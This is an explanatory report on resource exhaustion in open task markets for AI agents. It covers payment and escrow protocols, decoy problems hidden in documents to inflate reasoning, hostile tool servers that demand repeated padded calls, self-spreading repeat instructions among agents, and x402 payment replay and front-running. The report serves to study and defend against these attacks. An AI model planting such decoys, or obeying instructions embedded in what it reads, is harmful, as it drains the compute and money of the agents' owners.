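# Resource exhaustion attacks and stake-based access control in open task markets for AI agents

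## What is an open task market, and what in it can run out?

An open task market allows any AI agent to post, claim or check paid tasks without an operator's prior approval. Here, an AI agent is a program built on a large language model that plans and acts for a person, a firm or another agent, often with its own budget. The requester posts a task and pays for it, the worker performs it, and the verifier judges the result. One agent may hold all three roles at different times, and people may hold them too.

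Task markets for programs are much older than language models. Under the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, one program announced a task, others bid for it, and the announcer chose among the bids. Now the programs can belong to different owners. In *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that such agents, in an open network, cannot count on a shared identity provider, audit mechanism, reputation system or means of settlement, and that they join and leave freely. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine a robot that pays a second robot for the time and energy to do a job nearby, while the second robot pays a third agent for information on whether the price is fair.

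The same openness lets in agents that try to harm others. In a resource exhaustion attack, an attacker deliberately uses the market to make others run out of compute, quota, money, task slots or checking capacity. The attacker may profit, for instance by disabling a competitor, or may accept a loss to inflict a larger one. Using a market's rules to make others lose money or time, even at some loss to oneself, is usually called griefing.

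### From posting to payment

Two documents describe the stages of a task in enough detail to show how money moves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for how agents should hand work to one another, though nobody runs the whole framework. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for one part of the process, holding and releasing payment. It uses a smart contract, a program that moves money according to fixed rules. The program runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together.

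Suppose a requester will pay $20 to have a software library translated into another programming language. Before posting the job, it spends tokens, the units of text by which model providers bill, on dividing the work and writing a specification. Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing the job until a verifier can check each piece, for example with automated tests. Under ERC-8183, the requester then creates a job in a state called Open. At this point the contract holds no money. The requester has paid the ledger's transaction fee, known as gas, and can cancel at any time.

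Workers read the specification and decide what to bid. Each pays for its own reading, and only the winner has a chance of earning that money back. ERC-8183 allows an optional bidding add-on in which workers sign their offers off the ledger, at no charge, and the requester submits the winning signature to prove that the worker named that price. The requester moves the $20 into escrow only after this, and a third party or a program holds it until someone accepts or refuses the work. The job is now Funded, and the requester can no longer withdraw the money on its own. Tomašev and colleagues want the worker to lock up some of its own money too before it begins.

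During execution the worker pays all costs, including tokens, computing time, and fees for outside services. It may also sub-delegate, for example by hiring a second worker to write the tests. It then becomes the requester in a separate contract and has to fund a second escrow before it has been paid itself. Each further subcontract ties up more money for the same work. The original requester has no agreement with the subcontractor, so the first worker is liable for the subcontractor's mistakes and must seek its own remedy from the subcontractor.

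The method of checking determines who supplies the money or computation for it. A requester can run the tests itself or hire an auditor. It can also ask the worker for a cryptographic proof that a given program produced the output, which takes extra computation, or have several agents judge the result and reward those who side with the majority. ERC-8183 is simpler and gives one address, which may be the requester's own, the sole power to approve submitted work. The reference code can pay this verifier a percentage of the price, but only on approval, so a verifier that reads a long submission and correctly rejects it gets nothing from the contract.

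Approval releases the $20 to the worker, less any fees. Refusal returns the full sum to the requester and leaves the worker to cover its own costs. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone may trigger a refund, even if the worker has delivered. The standard has no appeal process. Tomašev and colleagues add one in which the result stands unless the requester challenges it within a set period and posts a bond matching the worker's deposit. A panel of human experts or AI agents may then have to rule on the challenge.

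Agents therefore start using resources as soon as the first one reads the task, but the requester commits its money only after the bidding, and the worker receives it only at the end. An attacker can exploit either delay.

### The resources at risk

| Resource | Who loses it | When it comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Model tokens and compute | Whoever reads, performs or checks the task | Never |
| API quota (the number of calls a service allows) | Every agent that draws on the same allowance | When the service resets the limit |
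| Task slots | The requester whose job is occupied, and workers who wanted it | When the job ends or expires |
| Money in escrow or on deposit | The party that locked it | At settlement or expiry |
| Attention of verifiers and human reviewers | Everyone whose results are waiting | As the backlog clears |

Tokens cannot be recovered once a model has processed them. A slot or an escrow balance returns intact, so an attacker does damage by delaying others and has to keep occupying it. Slots are particularly limited under ERC-8183, where each job has one worker and the requester cannot name another after choosing one.

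Exhausted human attention is harder to detect than an exhausted API, which returns an error. Tomašev and colleagues note that long reasoning traces and constant switching between cases make reviewers worse at finding errors, and that reviewers who receive too many requests may start approving by habit. An attacker could therefore flood the queue to get bad work accepted.

Protective measures such as negotiation, contracts and verification also use up resources. Tomašev and colleagues infer that short, low-stakes tasks below a certain level of complexity should skip these measures, because the overhead could exceed what the task is worth. Any defence for a market of very small jobs therefore needs to keep its overhead below the value of those jobs.

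### Deposits, charges and the amplification factor

Escrow holds the payment for the work. A stake is also locked money, but it is a deposit that an agent makes to gain access and gets back unless it breaks a rule. Slashing means taking some or all of a stake after someone has established a breach. A transaction tax is a nonrefundable charge on every interaction that honest and hostile agents both pay.

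An honest agent loses only the carrying cost of its stake, mainly the return it could have earned on the money elsewhere. At 5 per cent a year, locking up $100 for a week costs about ten cents. Tiered staking sets the deposit according to what a task puts at risk, so basic tasks require little or no deposit.

Sybil identities are accounts that look independent although one party runs them all. They matter wherever a market grants something per account, such as a free claim or a vote on a result, because a party with a thousand accounts gets it a thousand times.

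The amplification factor measures how efficient an attack is:

amplification factor = loss caused to others ÷ cost to the attacker

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker pays two cents in transaction fees to post a long, worthless specification. Fifty workers read it before deciding whether to bid, and each spends four cents on tokens. Together they lose $2.00, so the factor is 100. If all but five had rejected the task on its title alone, at negligible cost, the loss would have been 20 cents and the factor 10. A defence can therefore either raise what the attacker pays or lower what each victim spends before it knows who it is dealing with. A factor above one means that the victims together lose more than the attacker pays, but not that the attacker profits.

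### The infrastructure in late 2026

Four protocols supply most of the parts of such a market. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) carries the messages. An agent publishes a card describing its skills, and other agents use A2A to contact it, assign it a task and follow its progress. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that more than 100 technology companies support A2A. The protocol does not establish whether the other agent is trustworthy. The other three protocols are x402 for payment (May 2025), ERC-8004 for identity (August 2025) and ERC-8183 for escrow (February 2026), as dated in *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026).

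The payment protocol, x402, came from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and is named after a long-unused web status code, 402 "Payment Required". When an agent requests something from a server, the server returns that code with a price, a payment address and the currencies it accepts. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the server grants access. The agent needs no account or human approval. There is no escrow, and the agent pays before it sees the goods.

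Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports figures from Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, showing that the running total of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, rose from roughly 1,500 in the middle of 2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. Over 87 per cent of these payments were for less than ten cents. For all chains together, FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) gives more than 165 million payments worth over $50 million, or roughly 30 cents each. If other chains resemble Base, a minority of larger payments therefore accounts for most of the money. Zhang and colleagues cite more than 160 million payments for the year before June 2026 alone. Either traffic nearly stopped over the summer or, more likely, the two sources count payments differently.

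These numbers show that agents pay one another and ordinary services on a large scale. They are much weaker evidence about full task markets, because agents mostly buy model calls, live data or code tools at posted prices, with no bidding and no checking. Grigera Naón also reports that by the third quarter of 2026 the median new wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit, down from 73 days in late 2025. Spending at once is now normal for a new account, so a market that treated it as a warning sign would stop most honest newcomers.

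ERC-8004, a proposed standard for applications on the Ethereum blockchain, covers identity and feedback. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It defines three registries. In the Identity Registry, each agent holds a token that points to a file describing its services. In the Reputation Registry, clients leave scores, many of them false. The Validation Registry holds the results of independent checks. Ethereum's published specification leaves payment out of scope and calls for security in proportion to the value at risk, for tasks ranging from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis.

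Registrations are growing much faster than the market behind them. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026 and found more than 170,000. Only 3 per cent of those on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid file and at least one working endpoint, so a client could reach only about 12,000 agents. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 identities, almost half of that chain's total. Some bulk registration is innocent, since platforms register agents for their users, but it makes the number of identities a very poor guide to the number of parties. The Validation Registry, the part meant for high-stakes work, had no confirmed deployment on any of the three main networks as of 13 May. By October, Zhang and colleagues put the number of agent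 identities in blockchain-based markets above 550,000.

ERC-8183, the escrow standard, is still a draft. Crapis and colleagues recommend pairing it with ERC-8004, so that finished and refused jobs count toward an agent's reputation. They also describe an extension that makes ERC-8183 compatible with x402. The agent signs its instruction, and a relay service submits it to the ledger and pays the gas. This helps honest agents with little money, but it also means a requester can post a job for free unless the relay passes on the fee.

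### Exhaustion among the other threats

Tomašev and colleagues group the threats to delegation by their source. Hostile workers can steal a task's data, return subtly corrupted results, manipulate the AI systems that check their output, seek permissions they should not have, or plant backdoors in otherwise acceptable work. Hostile requesters can commission illegal work, probe a worker's defences, slip malicious instructions into a task, copy a worker's model through repeated queries, or report false failures to ruin a rival's reputation. Other threats concern the market as a whole, including Sybil attacks, collusion, self-spreading prompts, flaws in payment contracts, and too many agents depending on the same few models.

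The list of attacks by hostile workers includes resource exhaustion, in which a worker deliberately consumes excessive computational or physical resources or overwhelms shared APIs. Workers can do this, but the classification is too narrow because requesters can exhaust resources too. In the example above, the worthless specification came from a requester, and the losses fell on workers who had not been hired.

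Zhang and colleagues give a more precise example of how a buyer can exhaust a resource. Their protocol, AgentValve, admits a payment only if a chain of trust links connects buyer and seller, and each link has a finite capacity. A hostile buyer can route payments through honest agents and then file negative feedback, which permanently uses up capacity on every link along the route. AgentValve limits this damage by capping each route at H links. The attacker has to earn the first link that leads through honest agents by paying honest sellers, so at most H − 1 other links can lose capacity. Zhang and colleagues prove that total depletion cannot exceed H − 1 times what the attackers have paid to honest agents. With a cap of four links, the amplification factor is therefore at most three, and purpose-built attacks reached that bound in the paper's experiments.

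Exhaustion can also happen without an attacker. Tomašev and colleagues warn that one failed task may set off a cascade of reassignments that overwhelms the market, and a hostile agent could presumably start such a cascade on purpose by claiming work and dropping it. Their deposits cover some of these cases better than others. The worker locks a stake before it starts, but the requester posts a bond only when it disputes a result, so an agent that posts tasks and never hires anyone has no deposit to lose.

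## How can one agent make others burn compute?

Much of the cost of running an agent in an open task market comes from processing text that strangers wrote. A worker reads the requester's specification, the replies of the tools it calls, and messages from other agents. The worker's owner pays for all of it, and for the reasoning tokens that many models produce before they answer. Anyone who supplies this text therefore has some influence over the bill, even without the owner's password or access to the owner's machines.

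Experiments in 2025 and 2026 mostly measured this influence by dividing the tokens an agent used under attack by the tokens it used normally. This ratio leaves out the resources the attacker uses, so it is not an amplification factor. However, a large ratio does suggest a large amplification factor when the attacker only has to write a short text once.

### Inputs that provoke long reasoning

Reasoning models use more tokens on some inputs than on others. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) exploited this by hiding a decoy problem in a document that the model had to consult to answer an unrelated question. The surrounding text prompted the model to solve the decoy, while the user saw an ordinary answer. Across three models, Sudoku puzzles took about 21,000 reasoning tokens on average, while questions from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which people find harder, took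 about 8,900. Kumar and colleagues suspect that a puzzle with many small, checkable steps keeps the model verifying and backtracking, whereas on an Olympiad problem the model explores less because it cannot check whether a step was right.

They then tested nine models on three sets of questions. On SQuAD, which asks about short Wikipedia passages, OpenAI's o1 went from 160 reasoning tokens per question to 7,440, a 46-fold rise, and still answered every question correctly. On FreshQA, which supplies longer sources, its reasoning rose 13-fold. The bill would have risen much less, because o1 already had to read about 7,300 tokens of source text per question, so its total token count did not quite double. Accuracy usually moved by a few points, with some larger drops, such as Claude 3.7's fall from 80 to 66 per cent on a set of murder mysteries. Newer models were no more resistant. Anthropic's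 Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

The tests on coding agents most resemble market work, because a worker hired to change software has to open the requester's files. Kumar and colleagues planted decoys in ninety instruction files, README files and pieces of code, and gave them to Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. Reasoning tokens rose by a factor of 1.1 to 12.7, and the finished programs passed all their unit tests. The low end of that range understates the extra compute, because the agents also wrote extra files to solve the decoys. Claude Code hardly reasoned more when the decoy was in the code, but its other output doubled, and it quadrupled when the decoy was in an instruction file.

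In a task market, the natural place for a decoy is the task specification, because every prospective worker pays to read it. In the earlier example, fifty workers each spent four cents reading a post that cost the attacker two cents. If a decoy multiplied their spending by five, they would lose $10 instead of $2, and the amplification factor would rise from 100 to 500 at no extra cost to the attacker. The attacker would not need to know which models the workers run, because decoys that Kumar and colleagues optimised against o1 also increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning twelvefold.

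The tested defences were weak. Commercial and open-source detectors of malicious prompts flagged nothing. Using another model to remove irrelevant text stopped the extra reasoning when the decoy was woven into the document, but it also removed facts needed to answer the question and cut accuracy by about half.

### Tool replies that prompt further calls

A decoy can make an agent use only so much compute per response, because providers limit response length. An agent that uses tools can get past this limit by making another call. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, altered tool servers built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An altered server replied that the job was still in progress and needed another call, and each call required the agent to write a long stretch of filler. After a set number of calls, the server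 returned the correct result.

The experiment covered six models and 464 queries. The largest increase was for Mistral Large, whose output on one of the two benchmarks rose 658-fold, from 87 tokens per query to 57,255. The smallest increase was 66-fold. These multiples are large partly because the tasks were tiny, each needing a single tool and a short answer. The absolute output, 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per query, is a better guide to how much compute such an attack uses. The agent went through the long chain and still gave the right answer in 76 to 96 per cent of queries, compared with a normal success rate of 84 to 100 per cent, so a customer who judges a tool by its results would probably keep using it.

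Safety models that examined the whole transcript flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the attacks, since nothing in the text was harmful in the usual sense. The attacks also slowed other jobs on the same hardware to about half their normal speed, because the long conversations filled the shared memory. Zhou and colleagues ran these tests in a simulator with canned tool results, so the figures may not apply to long tasks with many tools.

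A hostile reply can go on costing money after the call that fetched it. Many agents send the accumulated conversation back to the model at every step, and the provider charges for it again each time. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the formula. If the opening prompt has P tokens and each tool reply has T, then N model calls process

total input = N × P + (N(N − 1) ÷ 2) × T

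With P at 1,000 and T at 500, ten calls process 32,500 tokens and twenty calls process 115,000, so doubling the number of calls more than triples the tokens processed. In a small test with a recent OpenAI model, when the first reply in a three-page search carried 400 tokens of padding, the next three calls each grew by just over 400 tokens. When every reply carried the padding, those calls grew by 404, 812 and 1,214 tokens. The agent completed the search in all eight sessions.

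In a larger set of runs, 69 attack sessions with known prices cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most, while none of nine ordinary sessions cost more than 2.5 cents. The ordinary sessions performed a different task, so the comparison is rough. When Zhang, Xia and colleagues held both kinds of session to four turns, the attacks raised the cost by 31 per cent at most, and one variant barely raised it at all, so most of the extra cost comes from prolonging the session. Their most striking figure, 14,293, comes from comparing a session's total input with that of its first call, and any long session scores high on that measure.

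Deleting old replies would stop the repeated charges, but agents then completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. With short summaries in place of the full replies, they completed 10 or 11. Few developers limit the cost. Zhang, Xia and colleagues audited 95 randomly chosen public MCP repositories and found that 17 had a working safeguard of this kind and one capped spending. They also cite two studies from other groups. Clawdrain measured a six- to sevenfold rise in tokens in a production-like deployment, and AgentDoS found 36 resource-exhaustion flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents. The increase in a working system may be closer to Clawdrain's than to the multiples in the hundreds reported in *Beyond Max Tokens*.

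### Loops and stalled coordinators

Some agents can keep running even without a hostile server. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that keeps triggering costly or state-growing actions with no effective stopping bound. In one of its examples, a program adds each web search result to the history and calls the model again, and this repeats until the model no longer outputs a request for another search.

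Two agents can form such a loop by answering each other. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a red-teaming exercise in which researchers attacked deployed agents. Someone other than the owner induced two agents to relay each other's messages, and the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. It later emerged that a user had stepped in every few messages to make the agents write more, so the loop did not sustain itself. The token use was also modest, about the same as for a single query in the tool-call experiments. The case is better evidence that an outsider can cause an owner's agents to use tokens than that this use grows out of control.

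Loops can also spread between agents. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) gave one agent in a group an instruction to keep repeating itself and to pass the same instruction to its neighbours. Agents that complied stopped doing anything else. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which are now old models. In a star layout, where every message goes through one central agent, 92 to 98 per cent of agents were blocked after about four turns. In random layouts, 67 to 75 per cent were blocked after about six. The experiment measured blocked agents, not tokens or finished tasks. Agents in an open market have different owners, models and instructions, which ought to slow the spread, though the experiment did not test this.

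The star layout resembles a job in which one coordinator divides the work among subcontractors. An attack on the coordinator can harm the subcontractors without spreading to them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of agent security, that slowing a manager makes the whole network that depends on it wait, at very low cost to the attacker. An idle subcontractor may use no tokens, but it loses time, its task slot stays occupied and its deposit stays locked. Suppose twenty subcontractors each rent a machine at $1 an hour, and a decoy holds up their coordinator for thirty minutes. Together they lose $10 in rent, although only the coordinator received the decoy. If they time out and start again, they also pay for the repeated work.

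Coordinators also stall without being attacked. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collects developers' reports of chains that stopped after the first agent and of a manager that never delegated its query. A market that slashed an agent's stake for every stall would therefore punish agents for many ordinary bugs.

### Bait proposals in a simulated marketplace

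The experiments so far tested attacks on single agents or cooperating teams. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated a market with hostile traders. Eighteen honest agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and had to barter for the other two over 200 rounds. They could hand a trade to a neutral mediator, which guaranteed delivery if both sides used it. Hostile agents joined in three waves and numbered 16 by round 151.

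Ng and Shen wrote six successive prompts for the hostile agents. Agents given the sixth prompt sent 1,099 private messages that cited real trades and added insinuations nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. They also sent 766 bait proposals, attractive offers meant to use up the honest agents' production and the limited text their models can attend to. Honest agents' total utility was 13.3 per cent lower than against hostile agents that just cheated on every trade.

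These results don't show how much of the 13.3 per cent fall in utility was due to the bait. The fifth prompt also spread lies between trading partners but sent no bait, and it lowered utility by 2.4 per cent. The difference of about 11 points can't be attributed to the bait alone, because the sixth prompt also changed the messages. Its insinuations were harder to disprove, and Ng and Shen link them to a 28.5 per cent fall in trades between honest agents in rounds 51 to 100. Each prompt also had only one run, and results varied widely: the third prompt, without bait, lowered utility by 6.7 per cent, while the first raised it by 14 per cent.

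Even a bait-only run would have provided little evidence about compute, because the simulation defines utility as the value of goods consumed minus the cost of producing them. Tokens spent reading a worthless offer count only if they lead to a missed or bad trade. Agents that accepted bait could also be cheated out of their goods, which is a different loss from wasted compute. The flood was also small. The 766 proposals over 150 rounds average about five a round, or one for each honest agent every three or four rounds.

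### Hard budgets

The obvious defence against all of these routes is to limit how much compute an agent may use. Limits that are easy to reset do not help much, because an attacker can make the agent fail and start again with a fresh allowance. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a budget designed to prevent this. It relies on the Host, a trusted program that the agent's operator controls and the agent cannot alter.

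Before work starts, the Host fixes a plan that divides the task into steps. The agent may change its approach within a step but cannot add steps. The Host gives each step one token allowance, based on honest runs of similar tasks. To set the allowance, the Host takes the 95th percentile of the tokens those tasks needed, corrects for past underestimates and adds a margin of 2 per cent. Retrying, restarting or renaming the agent does not renew the allowance.

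All model and tool calls go through a central meter, the Gateway. Before each model call, it reserves enough tokens for the input and the longest allowed output. After the call, it deducts the tokens used and releases the rest. Suppose a step has 50,000 tokens left, and the next call has 4,000 tokens of input and may produce up to 16,000. The Gateway reserves 20,000. If the call uses 6,000, the step has 44,000 left. Once the balance falls below 20,000, the Gateway refuses another call with the same maximum, even if it would probably have used far fewer tokens. Total token use therefore cannot exceed the limit, provided the metering is accurate.

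An interrupted step can draw on a recovery pool, which holds 10 per cent of the task's overall limit. All steps share the pool, which allows three attempts in total and is never refilled. Before each attempt, the Host checks what was actually done, for instance whether an order went through, and resumes from there.

Chen and colleagues tested the design on 127 customer-service and similar tasks. The comparison agent had the same plan but none of the controls. The results with the model Qwen3.8-Flash, at the heaviest setting of each attack, were as follows:

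| Attack | Tokens per task without the defence | Tokens per task with it | Change in success rate due to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None (76% in both cases) |
| Padding that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points (57% to 43%) |
| One very large tool reply | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| Repeated false error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points (43% to 48%) |

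The defence removed about 96 per cent of the extra tokens caused by oversized replies, 65 per cent of those caused by padding and under 30 per cent of those caused by false errors. The false errors had added only about a fifth to normal token use, so there was less to remove. The reductions followed a similar pattern with a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but the defended agent completed fewer tasks than the undefended one at the heaviest setting of each attack.

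Honest tasks were barely affected when no attack was under way. Success stayed at 76 per cent with Qwen and rose from 83 to 86 per cent with DeepSeek, and average token use changed by less than 2 per cent. Qwen lost five points on retail tasks and gained ten on airline tasks, but with only 39 retail and 20 airline tasks, each change amounts to about two tasks. The harm appears when an honest task comes under attack, as in the 14-point loss from padding.

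The recovery pool raised the defended agent's task completion rate under attack from between 21 and 31 per cent to between 55 and 64 per cent. With only a spending cap, the attacker could have made tasks fail instead of running up a high bill, which may suit a competitor just as well. It is unclear how much the allowance itself contributed, because the full design also limits the size of tool replies and drops old conversation between steps, and Chen and colleagues did not test these parts separately.

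The design also assumes more control than an open market offers. It suits a company that runs its own customer service, knows the steps of each task in advance, can check whether a refund went through, and has a record of honest runs for each model and type of work. A worker that takes the same kind of job every day could build the same setup. But for an unfamiliar job from a stranger, the worker would have no honest runs to base the allowance on, and its Gateway would meter only its own calls, not those of its subcontractors.

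### What a budget cannot stop

A budget limits how much each victim loses, but it doesn't stop or penalize the attacker. When Zhou, Zheng and colleagues capped tokens and tool calls, their attack still succeeded against most models and used as much of the budget as it could. The attacker can then repeat the attack on another agent, or on the same agent's next task.

Suppose each of the fifty workers in the earlier example spends at most ten cents reading a specification. One hostile post can then cost them up to $5 in total. The attacker still pays two cents, so the amplification factor can reach 250, and a second post can cost the workers another $5. Cutting the limit to one cent lowers the maximum factor to 25, but workers could then no longer afford to read a long, genuine specification. Raising the attacker's cost would take a measure such as a charge for each call or a deposit the attacker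 can lose.

A worker could also set a limit for the whole day, say $2. Twenty hostile posts would use it up. The attacker would have spent 40 cents, the fifty workers would have lost $100 between them, and none of them would read another specification until the next day, even one from an honest requester.

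## How can an attacker drain payments, escrow and task slots?

A token budget protects an agent's compute, but an attacker can also target its money and its place in the market. A seller may deliver a service and never get paid, or a buyer may pay and get nothing. Escrow or a dispute may freeze money so that neither side can use it. A worker may also claim a task and abandon it, which keeps anyone else from doing it while the claim lasts. Researchers have caused both unpaid service and payment without service on working x402 software. The risks of frozen escrow and abandoned tasks are inferred from protocol rules and arithmetic.

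### The gap between checking a payment and collecting it

An x402 seller usually relies on a facilitator, a service that checks the buyer's signature and balance and then submits the transfer to the blockchain. The check takes milliseconds and the transfer takes seconds, so a seller that wants to answer quickly delivers after the check but before the transfer completes. Card payments have a similar gap, but the card issuer reserves part of the cardholder's funds or credit when it authorises a payment, according to Four Pillars' *Centralized responsibility is all x402 needs*. x402 has no issuer to do this, and the buyer's balance can change after the check.

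Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, looked for faults around this gap. They sent more than 25,000 payment requests through their own copy of the system, on local blockchains and a public test network. They also probed four live endpoints that settle in test currency, and read the code of three software kits that developers use to add x402 to a service. They found five weaknesses:

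| Weakness | Stage | Result | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted or duplicate listings steer the buyer's agent | Choosing a seller | Agent pays a hostile seller | Check listings and limit duplicates |
| Seller keeps no record of used payments | Checking the payment | Unpaid service | Mark each payment as used before delivering |
| Anyone who sees a signed payment can submit it | Transfer | Buyer pays but gets nothing | Have the buyer sign the name of the permitted facilitator |
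| Seller delivers before the transfer is final | Transfer | Unpaid service | Reserve the money first, or wait |
| A web cache stores the paid answer | Delivery | Unpaid service | Forbid caching of paid content |

### Service delivered but not paid for

Li and colleagues sent one live endpoint 1,000 simultaneous copies of the same tenth-of-a-cent payment. In the strongest round, the endpoint delivered 248 answers and the blockchain recorded one payment, an amplification factor of 247 at the seller's price. The blockchain accepts each signed payment only once, but a seller cannot use that rule to check whether it has already delivered something in return for the payment.

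Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, ran much the same test with Coinbase's own facilitator on the main Base network. In 50 rounds of 20 copies each, three rounds produced a second delivery and none produced a third. That is a factor of 0.06, so the loss depends heavily on how the seller and facilitator set up their systems. They also cite a developer's report of the fault outside the laboratory, in which four of five simultaneous requests received the same proof of payment.

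The risk from transfers that are not yet final is harder to judge. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, a seller that delivered immediately lost up to 5.18 per cent of its payments to later reversals. But they assumed that the blockchain would reverse 5 per cent of transfers, and they observed no reversals on the test network. Waiting for twelve more blocks brought the measured risk close to zero and delayed final payment by about 25 seconds. They recommend waiting for at least three blocks for purchases under $1 and at least twelve for those above $10.

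Sellers of AI model calls have a further problem, because they don't know the cost until the model has finished. Under an x402 option called upto, the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller collects the actual cost afterwards. Ling and colleagues tested a deployment by the software company Thirdweb with bursts of 50 requests:

- With an authorisation of one cent, the service delivered answers worth 4.7 cents and collected a tenth of a cent, a factor of about 44. Each request had passed a check against the same unspent balance. The authorisation should still have covered about ten average answers, and only four payments went through, so the shared balance may not be the whole explanation.
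- With the default limit of ten transfers a second, the service delivered all 50 answers and collected payment for five, a factor of about 7. The facilitator checked payments much faster than it could collect them.

The sums are small because Ling and colleagues kept their total spending below a dollar. Few sellers are exposed in this way. In June 2026, the researchers found that only 8 of 915 merchants in Coinbase's public directory of x402 services offered upto.

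A fixed price creates a different shortfall. Two requests can produce the same visible answer while one of them uses far more hidden reasoning, as the decoys in the tests by Kumar and colleagues did. If the seller sets its price from the visible answer alone, then

(price ÷ lowest cost) × (highest cost ÷ price) = highest cost ÷ lowest cost

When a seller charges a fixed price for work of variable cost, lowering the price reduces the overcharge to honest buyers but raises the subsidy to attackers. Suppose an answer costs the seller between 1 and 16 cents. At a price of 4 cents, an honest buyer whose request costs 1 cent to answer pays four times the cost, and an attacker whose request costs 16 cents pays a quarter of it. Any other price would make one of these gaps larger. Ling and colleagues count up to 2,835 directory listings that charge this way, with a median price of one cent.

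Several proposed defenses limit unpaid service. A seller can hold back the finished answer until the transfer confirms. This prevents theft but not griefing, because the seller has still spent the compute. A facilitator can refuse a request at the start if it lacks the capacity to collect payment. An attacker can then no longer get free service by exceeding that capacity, though a flood of requests may crowd out honest buyers. The most complete option reserves the buyer's maximum payment in escrow before work starts, pays the seller the actual cost and returns the rest, but it adds fees and delay to every purchase.

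For long answers, the seller can collect payment in stages. By checking every 1,000 tokens, Ling and colleagues limited the loss from an interrupted answer to a tenth of a cent. Their full set of defences added about 28 milliseconds to a typical call. Their test of 500 requests included about 300 attempted attacks, and none succeeded. They describe all 500 as attacks, but 100 were ordinary queries and another 100 were queries that required heavy reasoning.

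### Paid for but refused

A signed x402 payment specifies the recipient and the amount, but in the usual fixed-price form it does not specify who may submit it. Software that handles the request in transit, such as a proxy or a logging tool, could therefore submit the payment before the facilitator does. Li and colleagues confirmed this on a live test endpoint. The early submission transferred the buyer's money, but the facilitator's attempt failed because the payment had already been used, and the endpoint refused the request.

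The money goes to the seller, so the attacker gains nothing and pays a transaction fee of roughly a cent. For a ten-cent purchase the amplification factor is about ten, and for a purchase under a cent it is below one. Since most x402 payments are smaller than ten cents, this is a poor way to do damage at today's prices. The attack would matter more for a $20 task. The buyer might recover the loss by showing the seller the transfer on the blockchain, if the seller is honest and has a process for such claims.

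A dishonest seller can keep the payment without doing the work. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, proposes holding the payment for an AI model call in escrow until the seller supplies a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed program. This would stop a seller from being paid after returning nothing or secretly substituting a cheaper model, but it would not show that the answer was good.

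Attackers can also influence which seller an agent picks. In a simulated directory, Li and colleagues added one listing with carefully written descriptions to each of 12 categories, and three language models chose the added listing in 69 to 72 per cent of decisions. When the fake listings were more ordinary, the attacker's share rose from 27.5 per cent with one listing to 60.2 per cent with five. Competition reduced the attacker's share. Five fake listings received 93 per cent of choices in document generation but only 13 to 20 per cent in the crowded cryptocurrency category. The experiment measured choices, and no buyer lost money.

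### Which repairs have reached users

Developers have adopted some of the repairs, often in only part of the system. Cantina's security audit *Coinbase x402* found that outsiders could submit a buyer's upto payment for the wrong amount. Coinbase changed the contract so that the buyer signs the name of the facilitator and only that facilitator can submit the payment. Li and colleagues (2026) found this protection in the upto contract but not in the fixed-price one. In June, 8 merchants offered the upto option, while nearly all merchants use fixed-price payments.

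The same audit led Coinbase to block zero-value payments, which could waste a facilitator's transaction fees or use up a buyer's authorisation without paying anyone. Coinbase also removed a data field of unlimited length that a hostile buyer could fill at the facilitator's expense. Four Pillars describes other ways to run up a facilitator's fees, including one on the Solana blockchain that makes the facilitator pay rent for accounts the attacker controls.

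Protection against reusing a payment is also partial. In March 2026 developers added a record of recent payments, but it covers only Solana and lasts only 120 seconds. x402's documentation now lists a payment identifier that lets a buyer retry a request without paying twice, and signed offers and receipts that could serve as evidence in a dispute. These are optional extensions that each seller has to add.

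Other gaps were still open when the two studies appeared. None of the four official kits that Ling and colleagues examined reliably tied a payment to the item the buyer had asked for, so a buyer could pay for one item and take another at the same price. None of the three kits that Li and colleagues studied included an instruction for web caches not to store paid answers. In their test, a common web server with caching enabled returned the paid content for all 1,000 unpaid requests. When the seller added the one-line instruction, that number fell to zero.

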